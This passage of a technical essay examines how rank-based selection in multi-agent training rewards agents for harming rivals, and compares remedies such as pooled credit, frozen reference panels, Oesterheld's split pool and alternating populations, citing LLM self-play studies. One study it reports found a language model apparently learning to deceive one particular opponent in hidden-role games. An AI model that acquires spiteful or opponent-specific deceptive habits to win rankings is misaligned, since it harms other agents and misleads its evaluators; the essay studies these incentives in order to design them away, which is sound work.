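With individual credit, each agent's learning reward is its own return. Zapping raises the attacker's reward from 10 to 12, so it learns to zap. With pooled credit, every focal player receives the focal mean, so zapping lowers the attacker's reward from 10 to 8.67 and it learns not to zap. Both cases use the same match, with the same two frozen players. Adding reference agents to a match therefore does not by itself stop rivals from gaining from each other's losses.

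If an attacker gains *a* points overall and its victim in the same group loses *h*, individual credit changes the attacker's reward by *a*, while pooled credit changes it by (*a* − *h*)/*m*. Pooled credit therefore discourages harm within the group whenever the victim loses more than the attacker gains. It doesn't protect background players in this way. If the attacker gained the same 2 points by zapping one of them, the focal mean would rise to 10.33.

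Pooled credit also makes selection harder. All six players in a match get the same score, so if the same six always play together, a designer can't use the scores to choose between them. The designer could instead compare whole groups, or reshuffle the groups and average each agent's pooled score over many matches. With reshuffling, a zap lowers the scores of the attacker and its groupmates by 1.33 each, so the attacker gains no advantage over its groupmates and falls behind agents in other groups.

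There are settings in between. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of *n* agents keep a share *s* of its own return and divide the rest equally among the others:

reward of *i* = *s R_i* + ((1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' returns)

When *s* is 1, this is individual credit, and when *s* is 1/*n*, it is pooled credit. If the six focal players share rewards this way, a zap changes the attacker's reward by 2*s* − 10(1 − *s*)/5, which is 4*s* − 2. The zap therefore lowers the attacker's reward once agents keep less than half of their own return, well before full pooling, where they keep one sixth.

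Willis and colleagues looked for this kind of threshold in three Melting Pot substrates. They started with agents trained on their own rewards, which tended to behave selfishly, and gradually reduced the share of its own reward that each agent kept. In one seven-player game, the group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. Reducing the share to 25% or 22% brought no further improvement. Under full pooling, each agent would have kept 14%. The threshold depends on the game, so a designer has to measure it for each one.

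A designer may want to avoid pooling rewards more than necessary, because it makes learning harder. Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms with individual reward and with pooled reward, and the pooled versions did worse overall. An agent that receives the group's average reward can't easily learn which of its own actions helped. It can also do nothing and still collect a reward, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem. In two of the games, some agents trained with pooled reward did well among themselves but scored close to random in the test scenarios. They had only met cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in the river-cleaning game, where each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning to others, only agents trained with pooled reward did significantly better than random.

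### A simpler score against a panel

The credit question does not arise if each match contains only one of the rivals, as in Chong, Ohsaki and Ng's study of evolving prompts, which uses two-player matches. The agents negotiate over three items. Each agent's result is the share of its own possible value that it obtains, from 0 to 1, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

Chong and colleagues write φ (phi) for the live score and θ (theta) for the panel score, which is an anchored score with a frozen panel *B* as the reference population. In the experiment, each of the 12 prompts faced five of the others for its live score. The panel contained six prompts from the first generation. If a prompt stays the same from one generation to the next, its live score can still change because its rivals have changed, but its panel score changes only through chance in the matches.

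The two scores treat harm to an opponent differently. In one of the paper's test situations, an agent must accept a last offer worth 0.2 to it or let the talks fail, which would lower its opponent's score by at most 1. Under θ, refusing only lowers the agent's own score by 0.2. Under φ, the opponent's loss offsets part of this, because the agent is scored relative to its rivals. By the relative-score formula, a habit of refusing such offers would lower an agent's relative score by at least about 0.11 in a population of 12 (−0.2 + 1/11). In a population of five, it could raise the score by up to 0.05 (−0.2 + 1/4), so the habit could spread.

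In each of 40 generations, Chong and colleagues added two new prompts and removed two old ones, with low-ranked prompts the most likely to be removed. They made each new prompt by merging an existing prompt with material from a more successful one. The population's average θ rose from 0.65 to 0.85 when the merge added short rules taken from the more successful prompt's behaviour, and from 0.66 to 0.74 when the language model rewrote the whole prompt. Selection in this experiment used φ, so the results don't show what happens when θ determines which prompts are kept.

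The second increase could come from selection alone. The best of the original twelve prompts scored 0.771, so removing weak prompts could raise the average to 0.74 without any prompt getting better. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as a success only if its final average beats the best original prompt. A scheme that selected on θ would need this check even more, because it would directly remove prompts with low θ.

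Panel scores are also noisy when they rest on few matches. Each original prompt played six panel matches per run, and the top score among the same twelve prompts ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 across nine runs. A scheme that selected on six matches would therefore often select for luck. The figure of 0.771 pools all 54 matches per prompt.

### Combining results from different opponents

Both Melting Pot and the panel score use a plain average over opponents, but there are other ways to combine the results. Suppose two agents, X and Y, each play four reference agents: P, Q, R and an exact copy of R. The table shows their returns and, in the last row, the highest possible return against each opponent.

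| | P | Q | R | Copy of R | Mean | Mean, counting R once | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 | **6.5** | 5.67 | 3 | **3** |
| Y | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | **5** | 6 |
| Best possible | 8 | 5 | 12 | 12 | | | | |

X has the higher mean, but only because it does well against R and R counts twice. Y is ahead if R counts once, or if only the worst result matters. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and the most it could have earned. X is better by that measure, because its largest regret is 3, while Y's regret against R is 6.

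The mean can hide serious weaknesses. In the 2023 contest, the top two teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) tested 43 programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors per match. A program called Phasenbott won by an average of 232 points and one called Shofar by 152. But Phasenbott lost by 112 points to its toughest opponent, and Shofar lost by only 17 to its own. Lanctot and colleagues suggest subtracting the worst loss from the average, which puts Shofar ahead, 135 to 121.

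They measure that loss by the opponent's winnings. This game is constant-sum. In games that aren't, this measure would reward an agent for harming its opponent, as scoring it by its margin does, so a designer should use the agent's own lowest return instead.

Selecting only on the worst case would choose the program that threw at random. Its worst loss was the smallest of the 43 programs, about 1 point, because no opponent can predict a random player, but a random player also wins nothing on average. A fixed panel can also understate how badly a program could lose. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new agents to beat each program, the worst losses averaged 420 points, compared with 316 against the existing programs.

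Villin and colleagues train the focal agent for the worst case. As it learns, a second process shifts weight towards the scenarios in which it does badly. In theory, this guarantees the agent a minimum score on any mixture of the training scenarios. In their experiments, agents trained this way were more robust than agents trained by self-play or on all scenarios equally. They recommend using the worst-case return when falling below some level would be unacceptable, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. With regret, the score isn't dominated by an opponent against whom no agent can earn much, but the designer has to estimate the best possible return against each opponent, for instance by training an exploiter.

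Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact copies. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, which is based on a game where two players each choose a mixture of agents that they hope will tend to beat the other's. The method finds a mixture that no other can beat on average, choosing the most even one if there are several, and uses its proportions as the agents' weights.

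In their example, agent A nearly always beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three are equally good, and each gets a weight of one third. If someone adds a copy of C, the plain average makes B look best, because B now has two easy opponents. Nash averaging splits C's third between the two copies, and all the agents still score equally. The original method covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with more players and mixed interests.

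Duplicates are common in populations under selection, because selection works by copying. In each of Chong and colleagues' runs with added rules, five to ten of the twelve prompts were copies of another by the last generation, so the live score increasingly measured results against the same few opponents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports that, in simulated data, adding eight clones to a set of eight agents generally made ranking methods less accurate. A frozen panel contains duplicates only if its designer includes them.

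Weights that ignore duplicates also give the designer less control. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that they prevent the designer from making an important task count for more, and that an agent's score may depend on only a few tasks. If one reference agent beats all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight. For a small panel, it is simpler to remove duplicates by hand, use the plain mean for selection and check the worst case separately. The contest's two-stage average partly followed this approach by counting each substrate equally, however many scenarios it had.

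Any of these methods can keep a score anchored, as long as the weights don't depend on the co-trained agents. Nash averaging normally calculates its weights from the results of all the agents it compares. If those agents include the current rivals, one rival's results can change another's score even if the two never play each other. A designer can prevent this by calculating the weights once, from matches among the frozen agents, and keeping them fixed.

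## Keeping rivals from affecting each other's scores

One rival's behaviour can change another's score when they share a match and each keeps its own return, or when a designer calculates opponent weights from the rivals' results. If the designer prevents all such effects, an agent gains nothing by harming a rival, whatever rule turns scores into rewards or survival.

### The zero-gain condition

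The condition is that nothing an agent does during the run can change a rival's score or the reference population. To see why this is enough, suppose a scheme gives agent A an outcome that depends on everyone's scores, such as a rank, a chance of survival or a difference from the rivals' average.

outcome for A = *F*(A's score, rivals' scores)

*F* can be any rule under which A never does worse by raising its own score. Now take two versions of A that behave identically, except that one also harms B. The gain from harm is the difference between their outcomes:

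gain from harm = *F*(A's score with the harm, rivals' scores) − *F*(A's score without it, rivals' scores)

Because A can't change the rivals' scores, only A's own score can differ between the two terms. The gain is therefore zero if the harm leaves A's score unchanged, and zero or negative if the harm lowers it. For a score relative to the average, the gain was −*c* + *h*/(*N* − 1), where *h* is the fall in the rival's score. Under this condition *h* is zero, so the gain is −*c*.

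The argument also holds when luck affects the scores. For any given set of random outcomes, the rivals' scores are the same with and without the harm, so their averages over all possible outcomes are also the same. A may still gain by picking apples that B would have picked, but it would gain just as much if B had lost nothing.

The condition needs to mention the reference population separately because changing that population can help A. Tougher reference agents may lower the rivals' scores, and agents that favour A may raise A's score without A playing any better.

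Selection works against a harmful habit only when the habit lowers the agent's own score. If an agent picks up such a habit by accident and its score doesn't change, selection won't remove the habit.

### Ranking without contact

In the earlier example, four agents return 20, 19, 12 and 8, and the top two survive. In a shared orchard, the third agent could take the second's place by zapping it. If each agent instead has its own orchard with frozen neighbours, the third can zap only those neighbours. Doing so lowers its own return from 12 to 11 and leaves the other three returns unchanged, so the same two agents survive. The designer still ranks all four agents, but zapping no longer helps the third one move up.

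Contact without comparison also gives agents no incentive to harm their rivals. If the four agents share one orchard again, but every agent that returns at least 10 survives, the third gains nothing by zapping the second. The returns become 20, 9, 11 and 8, so the second agent fails, but the third loses a point and would have survived anyway. The incentive therefore requires both contact and comparison. A fixed threshold removes the comparison, but the number of survivors then varies, so a designer with room for exactly two agents still has to compare them.

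Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) reach a similar conclusion about animals in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. They assume a fixed number of places in the next generation, so harming some animals frees places for others. In a well-mixed population of *N*, an animal's own offspring get 1/*N* of the freed places. Suppose an act loses the animal 1 surviving offspring and its victims 10. It frees 11 places, so the animal benefits if 11/*N* is greater than 1, or when the population is smaller than 11. This is the same threshold as for the zap under a relative score. Patel and colleagues call such harm selfish rather than spiteful, because it evolves only through the freed places that go to the harmer's own offspring. If all the freed places went to a population where the harmer had no offspring, it would gain nothing.

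Experiments with people have found similar effects. Cason, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*, varied who competed with whom in a game where strangers could help or hurt each other. When people competed only within the isolated group they interacted with, they often hurt others out of spite or in retaliation. When competition extended across several groups, they hurt others mainly to punish free-riders, and they cooperated more. *Local Competition Amplifies the Corrosive Effects of Inequality* describes a game with 1,205 participants in which inequality increased conflict and destroyed wealth, especially when people competed with the partners they interacted with.

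Widening the competition reduces what a player gains by harming an opponent, but doesn't eliminate it, because the player still competes with the people it meets. To eliminate the gain, a designer has to ensure that an agent never plays against its rivals.

### The split pool

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed a simple way to keep rivals from affecting each other's scores in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. His proposal is for tournaments where people submit programs for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every program plays every other, and the organiser rewards the highest-ranked.

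To show the problem, he adds an option to the game. Occasionally, a player can deduct 100 points from its opponent without losing any of its own. The opponent doesn't notice, so it can't retaliate. If the organiser paid each entrant in proportion to its points, nobody would have a reason to use this option, but under a ranking, a player would always want to use it and would even give up a few of its own points to do so.

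Paying in proportion to points would solve the problem, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. It would reward people merely for entering, and an entry fee to offset this might bring the contest under gambling law. Much of the reward is also prestige, which an organiser can't hand out in proportion to points.

His solution is to divide the entrants at random into Group A and Group B. Each program in Group A plays every program in Group B and none in its own group. The organiser then ranks Group A by the points its members earned against Group B, and ranks Group B in the same way.

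Suppose a program in Group A takes 100 points from one opponent in Group B. The opponent falls in Group B's ranking and another member moves up, but nothing changes in Group A. If the program takes 100 points from every opponent, even Group B's ranking stays the same. The program gains nothing in either case, so the zero-gain condition holds.

The split gives each program a smaller sample of opponents. With 40 entrants, each program faces 20 opponents instead of the 39 it would face in an ordinary tournament. (Oesterheld gives the smaller figure as 19, but the opposing group has 20 members.) If the differences between opponents are random, the error in a program's average score grows by a factor of √(39/20), or about 40%. Playing more matches against the same 20 opponents would reduce the error from luck within matches, but not the error from which opponents the program drew.

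This loss matters least in large tournaments, where harming one opponent is also less likely to change an entrant's rank. Oesterheld guesses that spite is a minor problem in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself, and that more complex games would offer more. The split also doesn't stop rankings from favoring risky programs over ones with higher average scores. If only the top places win anything, a program with a 10% chance of scoring 100 and a 90% chance of scoring 0 may be a better entry than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth.

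He also worries that outsiders will merge the two rankings. Anyone can run an ordinary tournament with the programs if the organiser publishes them. Even if only the scores are published, readers may treat the highest scorer across both groups as the real winner, and in a large pool that comparison is fairly sound. If the merged ranking brings prestige, competitors again have a reason to harm their opponents.

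If an organiser publishes each score as a distance from the best score in its group, a reader can still line up two groups' scales when both contain the same simple program, such as one that always defects. Publishing only ranks would prevent this, but would also hide whether the second-best program was nearly as good as the best.

In a training run, the designer is most likely to merge the rankings, since they usually want one best agent at the end. If the designer picks the highest scorer across both groups, an agent with 49 points that has pushed an opponent down to 40 ranks above that opponent, as in the shared orchard. A play-off between the two group winners against a frozen panel only partly fixes this, because an agent in Group A could still harm the strongest member of Group B during the group stage, so that a weaker one reached the play-off. Scoring every agent from both groups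 on the panel is a safer way to make the final choice.

Oesterheld compares his idea to a rule in academic peer review. When a conference accepts the best papers in each field, reviewers who have submitted papers have a reason to mark down competing ones, so organisers can assign these reviewers papers that don't compete with their own.

### Frozen panels and alternating populations

A split pool needs no outside agents, and its opponents are as good as the current entrants. With a frozen panel, the designer has to find or train the members, and they don't improve. But every agent faces the same panel, so the designer can rank all the agents in one table, and the panel doesn't shrink when there are few entrants.

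A split pool and a frozen panel also differ when selection repeats. Oesterheld's tournament happens once, with finished programs. In a training run, the results of one round determine which agents take part in the next, so agents in a split pool can affect their rivals. Suppose A1 and A2 are rivals in Group A, and both average 50 points against each of 19 opponents. Against the twentieth, B1, A2 earns 90 and A1 earns 50, so A2 leads by an average of 52 to 50. If A1 lowers B1's score enough that B1 finishes last in Group B, the designer replaces B1 with a copy of another member. In the next round, A2 averages 50 and loses its lead. A1 can't do this to a frozen panel, because results don't change its membership.

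Evolving two populations in turn is a compromise between a split pool and a frozen panel. Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Balanced Wargames*, use it for a simulated battle between attackers and air defences. One population consists of attack strategies, each a list of seven settings such as the number of fast targets, and the other of defence strategies with fifteen settings. In each generation, the method works as follows:

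1. Simulate a battle between every attack strategy and every defence strategy.
2. Combine each strategy's results across all its opponents.
3. Choose survivors within one population only, and create new strategies from them.
4. Leave the other population unchanged. After a set number of generations, for example five, switch.

While the attack strategies evolve, the defences stay fixed and act as a temporary reference population. An attack strategy can't change the defences or the scores of other attack strategies, so the zero-gain condition holds until the defences start to evolve. The defences then adapt to the attackers they have faced. One attacker's tactics can lead to a defence that is worse for its rivals, although each attacker is only one of many that the defences adapt to.

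The method takes a lot of computation, since two populations of 50 would need 2,500 simulated battles per generation. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain that combining results across all opponents keeps a strategy from winning by overfitting to one of them. Raj and colleagues alternate the populations so that they don't both drift at once. Neither purpose concerns spite, and the wargame couldn't show whether the method reduces it, because harming the other side is the task itself. The attackers aim to do more damage and to spend less relative to the defence, and the defence has the same objectives with the signs reversed. A designer using the method where both sides could do well would have to score each agent by its own return.

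### Damage through shared training

An agent can affect its rivals' scores even if it plays only frozen opponents in its scored matches, because the agents may train together between those matches. Anything that makes a rival learn less will lower that rival's anchored score later.

Suppose four agents train in one orchard, and each then plays scored matches with a frozen panel, without the other three. If they leave each other alone in training, all four score 50. If A instead spends part of each training episode driving B away from the trees, B picks few apples, has little reward to learn from, and later scores 42. A loses some practice and scores 49. If selection uses the difference from the rivals' average, A comes out about 1.7 points ahead, because its own score falls by 1 while its rivals' average falls by 8/3. If selection drops the lowest-ranked agent, B is removed and A stays. The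 interference would not appear in the records of the scored matches, because A and B never met in them.

An agent can also teach a rival a strategy that scores badly against the panel. In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner gets nothing. If A always defects against B in training, B learns to defect. If the panel consists of tit-for-tat programs, B then earns 104 points in 100 rounds against one of them, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, while an agent that cooperates earns 300. To benefit from this, A has to cooperate with the panel while defecting against B, so it must be able to tell them apart. The Southampton programs used a coded series of opening moves to tell opponents apart.

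As with zapping, selection favors agents that do this damage even if the learning reward discourages it. This selection pressure may be weak, because a rival's score can fall for many other reasons, but scoring the agents more accurately on the panel would strengthen it.

The surest remedy is to train each agent separately with frozen partners, but then no agent learns from opponents that improve. A designer could instead combine the split pool with the panel. Agents would train only with members of the other group, but they would be scored against the panel and compared only with others in their own group for selection. An agent could still damage the learning of agents in the other group, but it wouldn't be competing with them for survival. It could affect its own rivals only indirectly, for instance by making a member of the other group so aggressive that it becomes a bad training partner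 for them.

A fixed pass mark on the panel would also remove the incentive, because B's failure wouldn't help A to pass. Macé and colleagues propose selecting on absolute performance. A pass mark is a stricter form of this, because keeping the top few agents makes selection relative even when their anchored scores are absolute. When agents have to interact, Macé and colleagues also suggest giving each agent some reward for benefiting others, to counter the parts of training that reward spite.

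### Reference agents copied from the rivals

A designer who wants stronger reference agents may copy them from the current population. Freezing the copies keeps them from changing later, but the rivals have already influenced them.

Suppose a panel has five members, and every agent earns 50 points against each of the first four. The fifth is a frozen copy of agent A that recognises A's opening moves, cooperates with A and defects against everyone else. A earns 60 points against it, and the other agents earn 30. A's anchored score is then 52 and each rival's is 46, although they all earn the same against the other four members.

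A copy of another agent can cause the same problem. If A zapped B during training whenever B came near the best trees, B may have learned to keep away from A. A frozen copy of B will then keep away from A in A's scored matches, while A's rivals have to compete with the copy for those trees. It is therefore safer for a designer to renew the panel with agents from a separate training run.

### Shared resources

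Agents that never meet in a match may still affect each other's scores if they share resources. Suppose two language-model agents, A and B, do their scored tasks separately but use the same search service, which allows 1,000 requests an hour in total. If A makes 900 requests in an hour, B has only 100 left and may fail its tasks. If the agents share hardware and their tasks have time limits, A's long calculations may also make B fail by slowing it down. The same problem can occur in an environment that doesn't reset between matches, such as an orchard where A picks all the fruit before B's match.

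In each case, A might use the resource simply because it helps A, but under a ranking, A also gains from requests it doesn't need. Separate quotas and a full reset before each match would prevent both. If the resource is inside the match, such as apples that two rivals want, the designer has to keep the rivals in separate matches.

### Executive pay and benchmarks that firms can harm

Companies often tie a chief executive's pay to how the company performs against a chosen group of other firms. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. It filters out events that affect the whole industry, such as a recession, so pay depends less on luck. The other firms usually don't measure themselves against the company in return, so they serve as an outside benchmark, although the company can still harm them.

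Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, set out a simple model of the problem. An executive chooses how aggressively the firm competes, for example by cutting prices. Aggression *x* adds *x* − *x*²/2 to the firm's own profit and takes γ*x* from a competitor's. The executive's pay rises with the firm's profit minus α times the competitor's profit. The firm's profit is highest at *x* = 1, but the executive's pay is highest at

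*x* = 1 + γα

Here α is the weight on comparison and γ is the firm's power to hurt the competitor. The excess aggression is their product, so it disappears if either is zero. If γ is 0.5 and α is 1, the executive chooses *x* = 1.5, which costs the firm 0.125 and the competitor 0.25 compared with *x* = 1.

One test of this idea uses cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree on prices or output and so have less freedom to attack each other. If boards avoid relative pay because it encourages attacks, cartel members should use it more. The data cover 2,026 firms from 1998 to 2014, of which 106 belonged to a known cartel at some point. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to tie pay to a group of peers, and about 130% more likely in concentrated industries, where one firm can do more damage to another. After the authorities broke up a cartel, its members were about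 five times as likely as usual to drop relative pay.

None of these patterns appeared when pay depended on a broad index such as the S&P 500, which a single firm can hardly move. Among firms outside cartels, peer-based pay was also associated with higher costs and more advertising, while pay tied to a broad index was not. The evidence is indirect because it mostly concerns what boards chose rather than observed harm. It covers only cartels that authorities caught, and joining a cartel changes much else about a firm. Bloomfield and colleagues call their study a first step.

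A later study, *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition* (Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues, 2025), looks at hiring a competitor's staff as a way to hurt it. The study tracked employees moving between 1,113 firms and their competitors from 2009 to 2019. While a competitor was in a firm's benchmark group, the chance that the firm hired anyone from it in a given year was 3.1 percentage points higher, an increase of about a fifth. The effect was strongest for skilled and long-serving employees, who are hard to replace. Hiring in the other direction didn't rise, though it probably would have if the two firms had simply become more alike. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure of cause or intent. The firms also draw on the same pool of skilled staff, so a firm may benefit from the hire itself as well as from its competitor's loss.

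Rivals can also use information to harm each other. In *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans found that firms that pay their executives by relative share price routinely publish information that lowers their peers' share prices. The prices don't recover, which suggests that the information is true.

In a training scheme, the equivalent mistake is to score agents by their margin over the reference agents in the same match. Subtracting a benchmark can still be useful, for instance to allow for an unusually hard map. A designer can do this safely by subtracting the frozen reference agents' score from a separate match on the same map, which the agent being evaluated doesn't play in and so can't influence.

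### Which designs meet the condition

The table shows which parts of the zero-gain condition each design meets, assuming that agents don't share resources outside their matches. Each agent's score is its own return in every row except the one on margins.

| Design | Agents can't affect rivals in scored matches | Agents can't change the scoring opponents or benchmark | Agents can't damage rivals' training |
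|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone, with one ranking | No | No | No |
| Several rivals in each match with frozen agents | No | Yes | No, if they train together |
| Split pool, one tournament of finished programs | Yes | Yes | Yes, as there is no training |
| Split pool, with repeated selection and training across groups | Yes | Only within a round | Mostly; indirect harm through shared partners remains |
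| Two populations evolved in alternation | Yes | Only until the switch | Yes, if strategies don't learn between selections |
| Margin over frozen agents, one rival per match | Yes | No, because agents can lower the benchmark's returns | No, if they train together |
| Panel copied from current rivals, one rival per match | Yes | No | No, if they train together |
| Frozen outside panel, rivals train together | Yes | Yes | No |
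| Frozen outside panel, training across groups, ranking within groups | Yes | Yes | Mostly; indirect harm through shared partners remains |
| Frozen outside panel, each agent trains separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |

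## Choosing reference opponents that still teach something

If each agent trains separately against a frozen outside panel, no agent can gain by harming a rival, but the panel never improves. An agent can learn from the panel only while its choices affect its results. What it learns must also work against opponents outside the panel, or its anchored score will overstate its ability.

### When results stop varying

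Many reinforcement learning methods have the agent play the same situation several times, compare the attempts, and make the behaviour in the better ones more likely. If all the attempts end the same way, there is nothing to compare. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a method of this kind to train language models on hidden-role games such as Werewolves. The model played each starting position eight times, and the method compared each result with the average of the eight.

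Suppose an agent wins each attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all eight end the same way, so that the outcomes teach it nothing, is

*p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸

| Win rate | Chance that all eight attempts end the same way |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The formula is symmetric, so an agent that loses 95% of its matches wastes as many groups as one that wins 95%.

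Graded returns work with a wider range of opponents than wins and losses do. In the orchard, an agent that already outscores its neighbours can still learn to pick faster. But if frozen neighbours strip every tree before the agent arrives, it scores nothing whatever it tries.

To select among rivals, a designer needs panel members against which the rivals score differently. A panel member against which every rival earns 50 points adds the same amount to every anchored score, so it can't help the designer rank the rivals, even if each is still learning from it.

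### What the training curves show

An agent that keeps improving against the panel may only be learning the quirks of those opponents. Plotting a second curve of its scores against unseen opponents helps a designer distinguish this from the other problems.

| Problem | Score against the panel | Score against unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents too strong | Stays near the minimum | Stays flat |
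| Opponents too weak | Starts near the maximum | Stays flat |
| Saturation | Rises, then levels off near the maximum | Levels off |
| Learning the panel's quirks | Rises, and may keep rising | Lags behind, and may fall |

Saturation and overfitting can occur together. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model sets search tasks and another solves them. When the researchers froze the task-setter, the solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, and its scores on two separate question sets rose and then fell.

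In the main run by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B trained against a frozen copy of a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, and overfit while its training score was still rising. Between 180 and 240 updates, its win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the three training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in three other games.

After 180 updates, they also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never played. In these games, a majority tries to find a few hidden players. When the trained model played for the majority, reinforcement learning raised its win rate by about 17 points against Gemma and 16 against the new opponent. When it played on the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against the new opponent. The model had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular.

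### SPIRAL's comparison with self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against frozen opponents. Language models trained for 400 steps on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. In self-play, a single model played both sides and learned from both.

The researchers wanted to improve reasoning in general, so they tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and other academic questions. Self-play on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5%, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base from 39.5% to 49.6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained only 2 points.

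They then replaced the second player with one of three fixed opponents: a program that moved at random, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

| Opponent in training | Win rate at steps 16, 128 and 384 | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Not compared | Training collapsed, with no improvement |
| Mistral-Small-3 | Not compared | Early gains, then a plateau below self-play |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0%, 37.5%, 62.5% | Early gains, then a plateau below self-play |
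| The model itself | 52.3%, 51.7%, 50.9% | Largest gains |

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against Gemini had found ways to exploit it and had stopped learning, while self-play kept the challenge constant. The win rates don't establish this. Ordinary learning could also produce a rise from 0% to 62.5%, and at 62.5% the results still vary nearly as much as they can. By the formula above, only about 2% of groups of eight games would be all wins or all losses. All three rates are multiples of one eighth, so they may come from few games.

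The self-play figures are even less informative. They come from matches against a copy of the model from 16 steps earlier, which is bound to be about as strong. A model that had stopped improving would also win about half of these matches, which is another example of the Red Queen effect.

The benchmark results are better evidence, because Gemini had no part in them. The model trained against Gemini gained less on them than the self-play model did, so what it learned was less useful elsewhere. But academic questions only indirectly test how well an agent handles new opponents. *GIFT* (2026) reports that the choice of opponent mainly affected performance on the game used in training. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash with Qwen3-14B as the opponent raised a small model's success rate at tic-tac-toe from 46% to 75%, while its results on other benchmarks changed less, with some rising and others falling.

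### Other comparisons with a single fixed opponent

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer to other games. It trained one model on tic-tac-toe by self-play and another against a fixed expert. The expert-trained model did better at tic-tac-toe, scoring 88.0 when moving first, compared with 75.3 for the self-play model. At Connect Four, which neither model had trained on, the expert-trained model scored 20.4 and the self-play model 30.7. The expert-trained model also did worse at two versions of the cooperative card game Hanabi, though it did better at both poker games when moving second.

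When Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Kuhn poker, the model trained against a fixed opponent scored exactly zero in all five other games. They call this strategic collapse. But a model that had forgotten how to write a legal move in those games would also score zero, so the scores may be weak evidence about its strategy.

He and colleagues got the opposite result. After 40 updates of self-play, their model won 42.8% of the games it hadn't trained on, and near update 90 its outputs degenerated into text that ran to the length limit. The model trained against Gemma, with frozen teammates, reached 54.4%, but they chose that version using the same games they report. A second run with the same settings reached 51.4% after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% by update 180, slightly below the 39.7% at the start of reinforcement learning. Ten lighter runs, which they evaluated at a fixed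 point, averaged 45.8%. The advantage of training against a fixed opponent is therefore probably much smaller than in the best run.

All of these experiments used one fixed opponent at a time, so they show the dangers of a one-member panel. A larger panel can do better. Harper and colleagues' tournament winners had trained against more than 170 fixed opponents.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow an agent's skills can be after training against a single opponent. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and a search procedure kept the best ones.

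The first experiment ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. For 283 of them, at least one evolved program won or tied, but a single evolved program won or tied against only 27.9% of the 294 on average. The 283 figure describes a collection of specialists, with the right one chosen for each opponent. An anchored score rates one agent against the whole panel, so the 27.9% figure is the relevant one.

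In the second experiment, each run lasted several rounds, and each round produced a new program that could cope with the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed frozen. The researchers started runs from 96 different programs and tested the evolved programs against 317 human-written ones. Programs from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of the human-written programs, and one of the best reached 84.5%.

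The share rose even when each round used only the previous winner. Using more of the history mainly reduced cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, with 77% fewer when the history covered ten rounds instead of one. Later rounds also started their search from earlier winners, so some of the improvement may have come from searching for longer rather than from facing more opponents.

In Core War, a program scores higher by eliminating the others, so a designer who applies the method to a game like the orchard should instead score each agent by its own return.

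Variety in the games themselves seems to help too. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a larger model's play. With the amount of play held constant, its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 59.1% with 4 families of games to 63.5% with 23. With all 29 families, adding recorded examples beyond about 1,000 made little difference.

### Weak, equal and strong opponents

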